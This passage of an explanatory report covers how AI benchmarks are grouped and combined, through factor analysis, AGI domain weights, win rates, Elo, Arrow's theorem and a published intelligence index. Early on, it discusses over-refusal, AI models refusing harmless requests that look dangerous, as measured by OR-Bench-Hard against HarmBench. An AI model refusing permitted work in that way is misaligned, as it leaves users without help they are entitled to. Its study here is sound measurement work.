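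*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. But it also describes the correlations between the safety and capability groups as weak or negative, so the first finding may be due more to weak correlations among safety benchmarks than to a strong link with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks in its audit of safety tests for AI agents, and declined to infer a common safety factor.

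*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three factors. One factor, strict refusal, has HarmBench at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging the two benchmarks could give the same safety score to a model that refuses almost everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

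## Checking whether the capability categories hold

Every domain score assumes that certain tests belong together. The average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard shows what can happen when they don't. Labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" can also group mismatched tests. People take these labels either from theories of the human mind or from patterns in score tables.

### Categories borrowed from human psychology

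*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its capability categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten domains based on the broad abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

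| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The narrower abilities within each domain have their own weights. In vision, perception is worth 4 points, generating images and videos 3, visual reasoning 2 and scanning a complex scene 1. Speed consists of ten abilities worth 1 point each, so visual reasoning counts as much as reading speed and writing speed combined.

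The totals also depend on how the researchers divided abilities into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a standard list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these, all physical or sensory. They also split storing and retrieving long-term memories, a single ability on the list, into two domains, which doubled its weight. If they had kept it as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 28% instead of 27%.

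Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories gets nine points from those two domains, the same as a system with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed gets from its two. Yet a system that retains nothing between sessions lacks something more basic than a slow one does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because a total of 90% could hide a complete inability to form memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same domains with a formula in which one near-zero score drags down the total.

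Better weights would not show that these are the right domains. One argument for the borrowed list is that psychologists drew it up before anyone had seen an AI model's scores, so an evaluator can't drop the domains in which a favoured model does badly without anyone noticing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges this advantage, but adds that the framework's makers still chose how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the result. It says they should disclose those choices.

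Kearns argues against the list on the grounds that language models are too different from people for the theory to apply to them. For example, parameter count can help predict a model's test scores but not a person's. The categories that capture how people differ may therefore not capture how models differ.

Psychology doesn't supply a single list either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also has ten categories: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Maths has no category of its own, and speed is a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The paper calls its list a starting point and says that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI may have others that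 people lack.

How much this disagreement matters depends on what the score is for. As a definition of AGI, the ten domains are a formative index. They set out what a system must be able to do, so no pattern in the scores of AI models can refute them. But interpreting GPT-5's 7 out of 10 as a measure of a reasoning ability that will carry over to new problems is a reflective claim, which needs evidence from the models themselves.

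David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) looked for such evidence, in a study that Kearns summarises. They assigned 12 tests from an open leaderboard to CHC abilities in advance, but this grouping could not reproduce the correlations between the tests across 591 language models. The version that did fit had a general factor shared by every test and one narrower factor, which combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. This is evidence against the boundaries borrowed from CHC for text-based tests, but it doesn't extend to domains such as hearing, which the 12 tests did not cover.

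### Categories extracted from score tables

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers don't assign tests to factors in advance. A program finds the factors, and the researchers then name them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to an early generation of language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to later models, using different tests.

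| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers set the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Theory, then revision | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and a variance threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | Five factors, one of them dominant |
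| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

The 2023 and 2024 studies are out of date, since current models do far more than the ones they covered, but they still help explain why such studies disagree. They differ in their models, their tests, their rule for keeping factors and their rotation.

Burnell and colleagues named their factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Their models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, and only some had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Instruction tuning was therefore part of what separated these two factors, and they might not separate in a table of only tuned models.

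A few unusual models can also create a factor. Two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the "reasoning" factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the factor mostly describes how they differed from the other 27 models.

A factor can appear only if several tests share it. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on it. The ten did not include MMMU-Pro, which uses images, so the analysis could hardly have found a separate visual ability. Another result in the same paper suggests there may be one. When the researchers gave ten models visual puzzles adapted from an intelligence test, the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard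 benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that a separate visual ability exists, but a single factor in text benchmarks is not evidence that models have a single ability.

### Rules for the number of factors

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single standardised test. In the example with two coding and two maths tests, the eigenvalues were 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the rule keeps only one component, even though the example was built to have two blocks of correlated tests.

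The rule would find both blocks if there were more tests. With *m* tests in each subject and the same correlations (0.8 within a subject and 0.6 between subjects), the second eigenvalue is

0.2 + 0.2*m*

The second component's eigenvalue is 0.6 with two tests per subject and 1.2 with five. The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, so adding the tests raises the number of "capabilities" from one to two, though the models haven't changed. Short batteries almost guarantee a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the rule to five benchmarks, where a second component needs more than 20% of the variance to pass. The first component accounted for 90%, which left too little for any other to pass.

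In wide tables, the rule instead keeps too many factors. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the size that Maimon and colleagues used, typically has a largest eigenvalue above 3 and more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Real shared factors leave less variance for noise, so this doesn't show how many of their eight factors are spurious. Maimon and colleagues also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, but that threshold doesn't screen out noise either. Their sixth factor, "social and ethical judgment", looks doubtful. Its strongest positive loading is 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it explains 14% of the variance in that test.

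Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison against noise:

1. Generate many random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each and put them in order of size.
3. For each position in the order, take the value that 95% of the random tables fall below.
4. Keep the real components, starting from the largest, for as long as they exceed that value.

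Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the eigenvalues for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks with those for random data. The first eigenvalue, 9.53, was above the random value of 1.79. The second, 0.91, was below the random value of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

This rule can miss real factors when the first one is very large. The eigenvalues of 12 standardised tests always add up to 12. The first was 9.53, so the other eleven added up to 2.47, an average of 0.22 each. The second was four times that average, but it had to exceed the second eigenvalue from random tables, where no dominant factor had used up the variance. In the four-test example, parallel analysis also keeps only one factor, because the second eigenvalue of random data stays close to 1 however many models there are.

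The number of models also affects how many factors an analysis finds. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), which studies behavioural tendencies rather than capabilities, found three or four factors in tables of 73 to 89 rows, but only one or two in tables of 14 to 18. Parallel analysis can also keep too many factors. It suggested 19 in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, but most were small side effects of the method, and the researchers settled on five.

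Another approach is to fit one factor, then two, then three, and see how well each version reproduces the correlations. This does detect the two blocks in the four-test example, because a single factor can't reproduce those correlations. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which selects the number of factors after which adding more improves the fit only slightly. Even the best balance between fit and number of factors may fit poorly. Their three factors had a CFI of only 0.70, on a fit index where the maximum is 1 and the customary minimum for an acceptable fit is 0.90.

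The number of factors can be uncertain even when the first factor is large. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis allows up to three. Models with two factors, or with more than three, sometimes predicted scores better. The evidence usually supports a range of factor counts, so a summary should not depend on one of them being exactly right.

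### Rotation: one set of correlations, several descriptions

Once researchers have chosen a number of factors, the correlations still don't determine what the factors are. Anyone can rotate the axes and fit the data equally well, as a map remains accurate when its grid no longer points north. These three descriptions all reproduce the correlations in the four-test example exactly:

| Description | Loadings of the coding tests | Loadings of the maths tests | Correlation between factors |
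|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.84 general, 0.32 contrast | 0.84 general, −0.32 contrast | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.82 coding, 0.37 maths | 0.37 coding, 0.82 maths | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.89 coding, 0 maths | 0 coding, 0.89 maths | 0.75 |

Before rotation, a general factor accounts for 88% of the variance that the tests share. After an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, a coding factor and a maths factor account for 50% each, and no general factor appears. An oblique rotation lets the two factors correlate, and their correlation of 0.75 reflects the general factor.

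Maimon and colleagues assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so the lack of a general factor in their results is not evidence against one. Zhu chose an oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, because an orthogonal one would artificially force them to be independent and spread their shared variance across them. The choice of rotation made little difference to the results of Burnell and colleagues, whose factors correlated only moderately (0.22 to 0.51).

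Different choices can also put the same test under different labels:

| Test | Burnell and colleagues (2023) | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Reasoning | Domain knowledge; precision |
| BBQ (social bias) | Reasoning | Entailment and bias |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Reasoning | Social and ethical judgment |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Comprehension | Domain knowledge |
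| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | Comprehension | General language understanding |

A "reasoning" score from one study can be compared with one from another study only if both use the same tests. The factor names are interpretations. Burnell and colleagues used an expert's annotations to guide their choice of names, while Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names from short summaries of each factor's main tests.

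### Taking model size out

A factor can also reflect something that isn't a capability. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size, and tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 parts of the BBH benchmark. One part involves detecting sarcasm, and another involves working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces.

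The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's parameter count, using an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing, and correlated the errors of these predictions. This shows whether a model that does well for its size on one task also does well for its size on the others. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

Size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but three quarters of the average correlation remains. The first eigenvalue also fell only partly, from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since models of equal size can differ greatly in how much data they trained on. A better measure would probably remove more of the correlation, although some of what it removed would be real improvement in what the models can do.

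Kearns next fitted an ordinary model with five factors. One dominated, with 72% of the shared variance and the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Size explained 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and proposed an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which gives size an explicit role. Model *j* has *n*ⱼ parameters, and its capability *k* is

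cⱼₖ = wₖ ln(nⱼ) + εⱼₖ

The weight *w*ₖ determines how fast the capability grows with size, and ε is how far the model departs from what its size predicts. The capabilities then determine the score on task *i*, through loadings λ and an error e for whatever is peculiar to the task:

ln[(sᵢⱼ − gᵢ)/(1 − sᵢⱼ)] = Σₖ λᵢₖcⱼₖ + eᵢⱼ

The score s is on the left, in log-odds and adjusted for the guessing rate g, without the constants that only shift and stretch the scale.

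In this version, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none dominates. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning that needs a feel for meaning, such as recognising sarcasm, and the third as keeping track of many steps. Including size also improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

However, the dominant factor broke up because of the switch from raw scores to log-odds, not because of the size term. Kearns also fitted the log-odds version without that term, and the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors may not be distinct kinds of ability. Each successive one starts to rise at a larger model size, so they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty, as the second component did in the earlier example of an easy and a hard test of the same ability.

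To test prediction, Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of results on the withheld task to fit how performance depended on those capabilities, and predicted the strongest 20%. The test is demanding because the predictions have to extend beyond the range used for fitting.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
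|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Structured capabilities did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing them by task is more appropriate and gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, working out when a person was free to go somewhere, accounts for 70% of the advantage.

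Scores on other tasks predict a model's score on a new task far better than its parameter count does, which would be surprising if the general factor were only a proxy for size. Kearns's results support controlling for size before naming any factors, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that the general factor is an illusion.

### A procedure for checking categories

Anyone who publishes domain scores can run the following checks on the score table behind them:

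1. Write down the categories and their tests before looking at the correlations.
2. Remove the effect of model size from every column. Where developers don't publish sizes, use release date, as Zhu does.
3. Fit the factors with an oblique rotation, and repeat with one factor more and one fewer.
4. Split the models into random halves, keeping each model family together, and refit on each half.
5. Refit on models from another period.
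6. Refit without one developer's models, leaving out each large developer in turn.
7. Compare the loadings from each refit with the original ones.

Tucker's congruence coefficient is a common measure for the last step. If a test has a loading of aᵢ in one solution and bᵢ in the other, then

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

By convention, a congruence from 0.70 to 0.85 is fair, one from 0.85 to 0.95 is good, and anything higher means that the factors are practically identical. These thresholds are too low when all loadings are positive, as they usually are for benchmarks. For example, a factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on four tests has a congruence of 0.85 with a factor whose loadings are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, even though the two emphasise opposite pairs of tests. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* offers a better baseline, the congruence that arises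 by chance after shuffling each column of the table separately and refitting.

Splitting the models by family, period and developer is a stricter test than removing models at random. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their models in each of five runs, and every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction, a congruence of about 0.97. But their 60 models came from only 24 families, so close relatives of the removed models often stayed in the table. They also rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible before comparing the two, which inflates the agreement. Changing the number of factors had a larger effect. With six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared, and the angles grew to between 43 and 60 degrees.

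Leaving out one developer's models can be the most revealing check. OpenAI and Cohere built 17 of the 29 models in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, and OpenAI built the two that dominate its reasoning factor. The "Claudiness" component, which contrasts agentic tasks with maths, could be checked the same way. If the contrast disappeared without Anthropic's models, it would reflect how Anthropic trains its models more than how the tasks divide.

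Splitting a small table makes the correlations very imprecise. Among 15 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.85. If a factor fails to reappear in half of a 30-model table, the cause may be noise. In that case the evaluator lacks evidence for the category but hasn't found evidence against it.

Three patterns in the loadings suggest that the categories themselves are wrong.

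**A test loads on two categories.** Burnell and colleagues found that MMLU had a loading of 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension. If an evaluator counts it as a reasoning test, a model that improves only in comprehension will seem to reason better. Splitting MMLU by subject may help. If it doesn't, it is safer to leave MMLU out of both category scores and report it separately.

**Tasks with the same label can measure different abilities.** Burnell and colleagues had labelled two tasks, bAbI and Dyck, as deductive reasoning, but neither clearly belonged to the reasoning factor (loadings of 0.40 and 0.28), and both loaded slightly higher elsewhere. Names borrowed from human tests need particular care. In a standard test of working memory, people search boxes for hidden tokens and have to remember which boxes they have opened. Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models a written record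 of every move, so the models had to use the information but not retain it. Human volunteers scored 0.90 without the record and 0.98 with it. The researchers acknowledge that a model's score on this version measures only part of what psychologists call working memory.

**Two names cover one ability.** To estimate the true-score correlation between two categories, the evaluator can divide their observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If "reasoning" and "maths" correlate at 0.80 and have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, the estimate is 0.80/√(0.85 × 0.80), or 0.97. Reporting them in separate columns would then suggest a distinction that the data don't support. Among Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, tests of social bias, common misconceptions and school maths correlated with each other at 0.92 to 0.97. That isn't enough evidence to merge them, because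 the two davinci models may be producing most of the correlation.

If two categories turn out to measure the same capability, the evaluator can merge them, and if the tests in a category don't measure a common capability, the evaluator can report each test's score separately. An evaluator can also keep a category that fails these checks as a formative index, if the summary's purpose requires it. For example, a hospital may want a "clinical work" score that combines reading scans with writing letters, even if the two hardly correlate across models. A high score on such an index gives no reason to expect success on a clinical task that the tests left out.

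## Combining scores by weights, averages or votes

A hospital that wants one score for clinical work has to decide how to combine its tests, and it can't determine that from correlations between models. Fitted indices derive their weights from the score table, but for the summaries below, the evaluator chooses the rule in advance. Some rules average the scores, and others count only which model did better on each test.

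### Arithmetic and geometric means

The weighted arithmetic mean of a model's scores x₁ to xₙ is

S = Σwᵢxᵢ, with Σwᵢ = 1

A weighted average lets gains on one test offset losses on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, ten points gained on one test make up for ten lost on any other, wherever on the scale they fall. This suits a buyer who weights each test by its share of their workload, because the average then estimates the expected success rate that Dhar and colleagues call generality.

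Giving tests equal weight doesn't guarantee that they influence the ranking equally. Suppose models score between 20% and 80% on one test and between 70% and 76% on another. The second test can shift a two-test mean by at most three points, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the first.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

A model that scores 90, 90 and 10 on three tests has an arithmetic mean of 63.3 and a geometric mean of 43.3. A model that scores 60 on all three gets 60 either way, so it ranks below the uneven model by arithmetic mean but above it by geometric mean. The geometric mean rewards proportional gains, so going from 10 to 20 on one test counts as much as going from 45 to 90 on another. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice when a job needs all the abilities together, as when an agent has to read a screen,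 plan and write code.

The geometric mean is sensitive to low scores. On a 40-item test, one more correct answer can take a model from 2.5% to 5%, which raises its geometric mean over three tests by 26%. A score of zero on any test makes the mean zero. The mean also depends on which level of performance counts as zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, adjusting for guessing turns raw scores of 30% and 40% into 6.7% and 20%, so the better model's score goes from 1.33 times the other's to 3 times.

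### Win rates and Elo ratings

The mean win rate ignores the size of scores. For model A among m models on n tests, it is

W(A) = (number of times A beats another model on a test) / (n(m − 1))

Stanford's HELM evaluation ranked language models in 2022 by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across the benchmarks. Ties count as half a win. The total number of wins is the Borda count, an old voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Mean win rate can combine percentages, hours and ratings without converting them to a common unit, but it counts a narrow win the same as a win by 50 points.

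Elo ratings take the strength of the opponents into account, so the models don't all have to meet each other. A program uses the Elo formula for the chance P that one model beats another, and finds the ratings that maximise

Σ n(A, B) × ln P(A beats B)

where n(A, B) is the number of times A beat B and the sum covers every pair in both directions. This suits open-ended work with no answer key, because a judge can often tell which of two reports is better without being able to put a number on either. The method assumes that one strength per model explains all the results. It can't represent three models that each beat the next in a circle, and the ratings inherit the judges' tastes.

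### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, and B beats A on the other two. An evaluator then adds model C, which comes last on the three tests that A won and second on the two that B won.

| | Tests 1–3 | Tests 4–5 | Wins before C | Wins after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2 |

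Adding C to the comparison puts B ahead of A by seven wins to six, though A's and B's scores haven't changed. A's win rate stays at 60%, while B's rises from 40% to 70% because B beats C on every test.

Elo has the same problem. If each test counts as one comparison per pair, A is 70 points ahead of B before C is added and 53 points behind afterwards. The new ratings imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but it does so on only two of the five tests. C could easily be a weaker model from B's developer with a similar profile, so a developer might improve its best model's rank just by entering a weaker one.

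One remedy is to count wins only against a fixed panel of reference models. Adding new models then can't change the order of A and B, although the choice of panel still affects it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule has some defect of this kind. Treat the tests as voters that each rank the models, possibly with ties. If there are at least three models and a finite number of tests, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

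- Whatever the rankings on the tests, the rule produces a complete ranking of the models with no circles in it.
- If every test places A above B, so does the summary.
- The order of A and B in the summary depends only on how each test orders A and B.
- There is no single test whose strict preferences between models the summary always follows.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition, as the example with C showed. Majority rule, which ranks A above B when A beats B on more tests than it loses, satisfies the third condition but breaks the first. If three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one.

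The theorem doesn't cover averages, because they use more than the rankings. Adding a model can't change the order of two others in a plain average of raw scores. But this advantage only matters if a point means about the same on every test, which percentage scores don't guarantee.

Rescaling can also bring the problem back by making the ranking of two models depend on a third. Suppose A scores 80 and 50 on two tests and B scores 70 and 58, so A's mean is 65 and B's is 64. Each test is then rescaled so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. If a third model scored 30 and 40, B's mean becomes 90 and A's becomes 78. If the third model had scored 0 on the second test instead, A would lead with a mean of 93 to B's 90. Fixed limits for each scale, set without reference to the models being compared, avoid this.

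Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measure a benchmark's diversity by how much model rankings differ between its tasks, and its sensitivity by how much the overall ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weak models. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

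For win rates, the reason is that two models can swap places only if some tests rank them differently. If A beats B on every test, A also beats every model that B beats, so adding another model can't put B ahead. Changing the weights in an average can't put B ahead either, as long as the weights are positive. But if an evaluator kept only tests that rank models the same way, one test would be nearly enough. The trade-off is a pattern across benchmarks and doesn't make every comparison on a diverse benchmark fragile, since a model that leads on nearly every test will usually stay ahead.

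### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. This table compares its weights with those of version 4.3:

| Test | Task | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
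| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Work from 44 occupations | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that a maintainer would merge | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a terminal | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | – | 15% |
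| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10%, harder subset |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | 15%, revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 10% | 10%, refined version |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |

The index is a formative measure because it assigns round weights to hand-picked categories, but Artificial Analysis describes it as a reflective one, calling it a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". The company also publishes indexes for particular professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that field's work. Its finance index gives 30% to agentic office work and 25% to business knowledge.

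The weights determine how much quite different achievements count relative to one another. A model can gain one index point by scoring 6.7 percentage points higher on FrontierCode or 20 points higher on GDP.pdf. On AA-Omniscience, it can gain one by raising its accuracy by ten percentage points or cutting its hallucination rate by 20. Someone who cares mainly about invented facts would want the hallucination rate to count for more.

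AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its results are Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis converts them with

(Elo − 500)/2000

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. An index point therefore takes 133 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so newcomers can't move it the way C moved B. The drawback is that two models can have ratings from fits with different opponents.

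The choice between averaging and stricter rules also arises within individual tests. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion for its task, and each task has about 13. If each criterion were met independently of the others, a model that met 92% of them would get full credit on only a third of the tasks. The best score is 33%, so a low score may hide work that is mostly right. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, but none if the model breaks a rule it was supposed to follow.

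### What the change of version did

Tests that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged make up only 35% of the weight in version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with a score of 58, the same score it had in the company's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, which used version 4.3.2. The two scores summarise different sets of tests, so they don't show that the model's performance stayed level.

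The position of open-weight models changed much more. The best one trailed the overall leader by 3 points in version 4.3. In version 5, the best is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 and trails by 12. About 8 of those 12 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, which are all new or revised. Kimi still scores higher than every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The wider gap could mean that the older tests overstated the abilities of open models, since the share of weight on tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%. It could also reflect the greater weight on science, where Kimi is weak. The totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

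### Recomputing the ranking

Artificial Analysis published enough scores to recalculate the top three models' totals under other weights. Each model's science score is 60% Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% CritPt. Subtracting the science score's weighted contribution from the total, then dividing by the remaining weight, gives the model's average for the other three categories.

| | Index | Science | Other categories |
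|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 62.4 | 52.5 |

The overall leader is last of the three in science. Changing the weight on science, while keeping the other categories in proportion, gives these totals:

| Weight on science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.6 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| 25% (published) | 58 | 57 | 55 |
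| 40% | 58.4 | 58.9 | 56.5 |

Astra overtakes Opus 5.5 when the weight on science reaches about 35%. The published totals are rounded to whole numbers, so the crossing point could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. Astra's CritPt score comes from its high setting, while its total comes from its maximum setting. If Astra did worse on CritPt at the maximum setting, the crossing point would be somewhat higher.

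The announcement gives no error bars for the totals, but the number of items allows a rough estimate. CritPt's harder subset has 40 problems and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks. Together with FrontierCode and Humanity's Last Exam, they give Opus 5.5's total a standard error of up to 1.3 points, before counting the other tests. Comparing two models on the same items cancels some of the error. If their results on an item correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their totals is again about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

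The effort setting affects the score far more than the weights or the noise do. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

The choice of weights can greatly affect a weaker model's total score. *aa intelligence index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. Its total of 26.0 doesn't represent any of the four scores well, and different category weights could produce any total from 13.0 to 40.6.

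### A routine for testing sensitivity

An evaluator can find out how far a ranking depends on such choices by recalculating it many times:

1. Set aside the pairs in which one model is at least as good on every test and better on one. No choice of positive weights can reverse them.
2. Decide which weights are defensible for the intended use, for example from half to double each published weight, before looking at who benefits.
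3. Draw a few thousand sets of weights from that range, rescale each set to add up to 1 and rank the models each time.
4. Repeat this with log-odds in place of percentages, and with the geometric mean or win rate where the use allows it.
5. Drop one test at a time. If the summary counts wins or rescales scores by the models present, drop one model at a time as well.
6. Report each model's highest and lowest rank, and how often it came first.

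Models A and B, the first two in this reference, illustrate step 3. A scored 80, 60 and 40 on coding, maths and vision, and B scored 60, 60 and 66. A leads whenever coding has more than 1.3 times the weight of vision. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, A comes first 43% of the time and B 57%. These percentages are shares of the possible weightings, not the probability that either model is better for a particular buyer.

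Step 5 needs no new data. If one model leads another by d points in total and by Δᵢ on test i, its lead without that test is

(d − wᵢΔᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ)

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one point overall and by four on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%. Without FrontierCode, its lead would shrink to (1 − 0.6)/0.85, or about 0.5 points. Without CritPt, where it trails by 11, its lead would grow to 2.3 points. Opus 5.5 stays ahead if any one of the four tests with published scores is removed, but the totals are rounded, so the order could actually reverse in the closest cases.

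If the weight on science is between 10% and 40%, Opus 5.5 and Astra each rank first or second and Sol is always third. If the weight can be anything from 0% to 100%, Opus 5.5 ranges from first to third, Astra ranks first or second, and Sol ranks second or third.

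## Selecting a few metrics to stand for many

Running every test behind a large index is expensive. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, note that evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM took 4,200 hours of GPU time. Developers also repeat their tests on many versions of a model during training. An evaluator can save money by running fewer benchmarks or fewer items from each. Dropping a benchmark loses whatever only that benchmark measures, while dropping items mostly adds noise, because the remaining items still test roughly the same things.

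### Choosing benchmarks

Go back to the two coding tests and two maths tests that correlate at 0.8 within a subject and 0.6 between subjects. Suppose someone keeps only some of them and adds up their standardised scores. The correlation between this sum and the total of all four is

r = A / √(B × C)

Here A is the sum of the correlations between the kept tests and all four tests, B is the sum of the correlations among the kept tests, and C is the sum of the whole table, which is 12. These sums include each test's correlation of 1 with itself.

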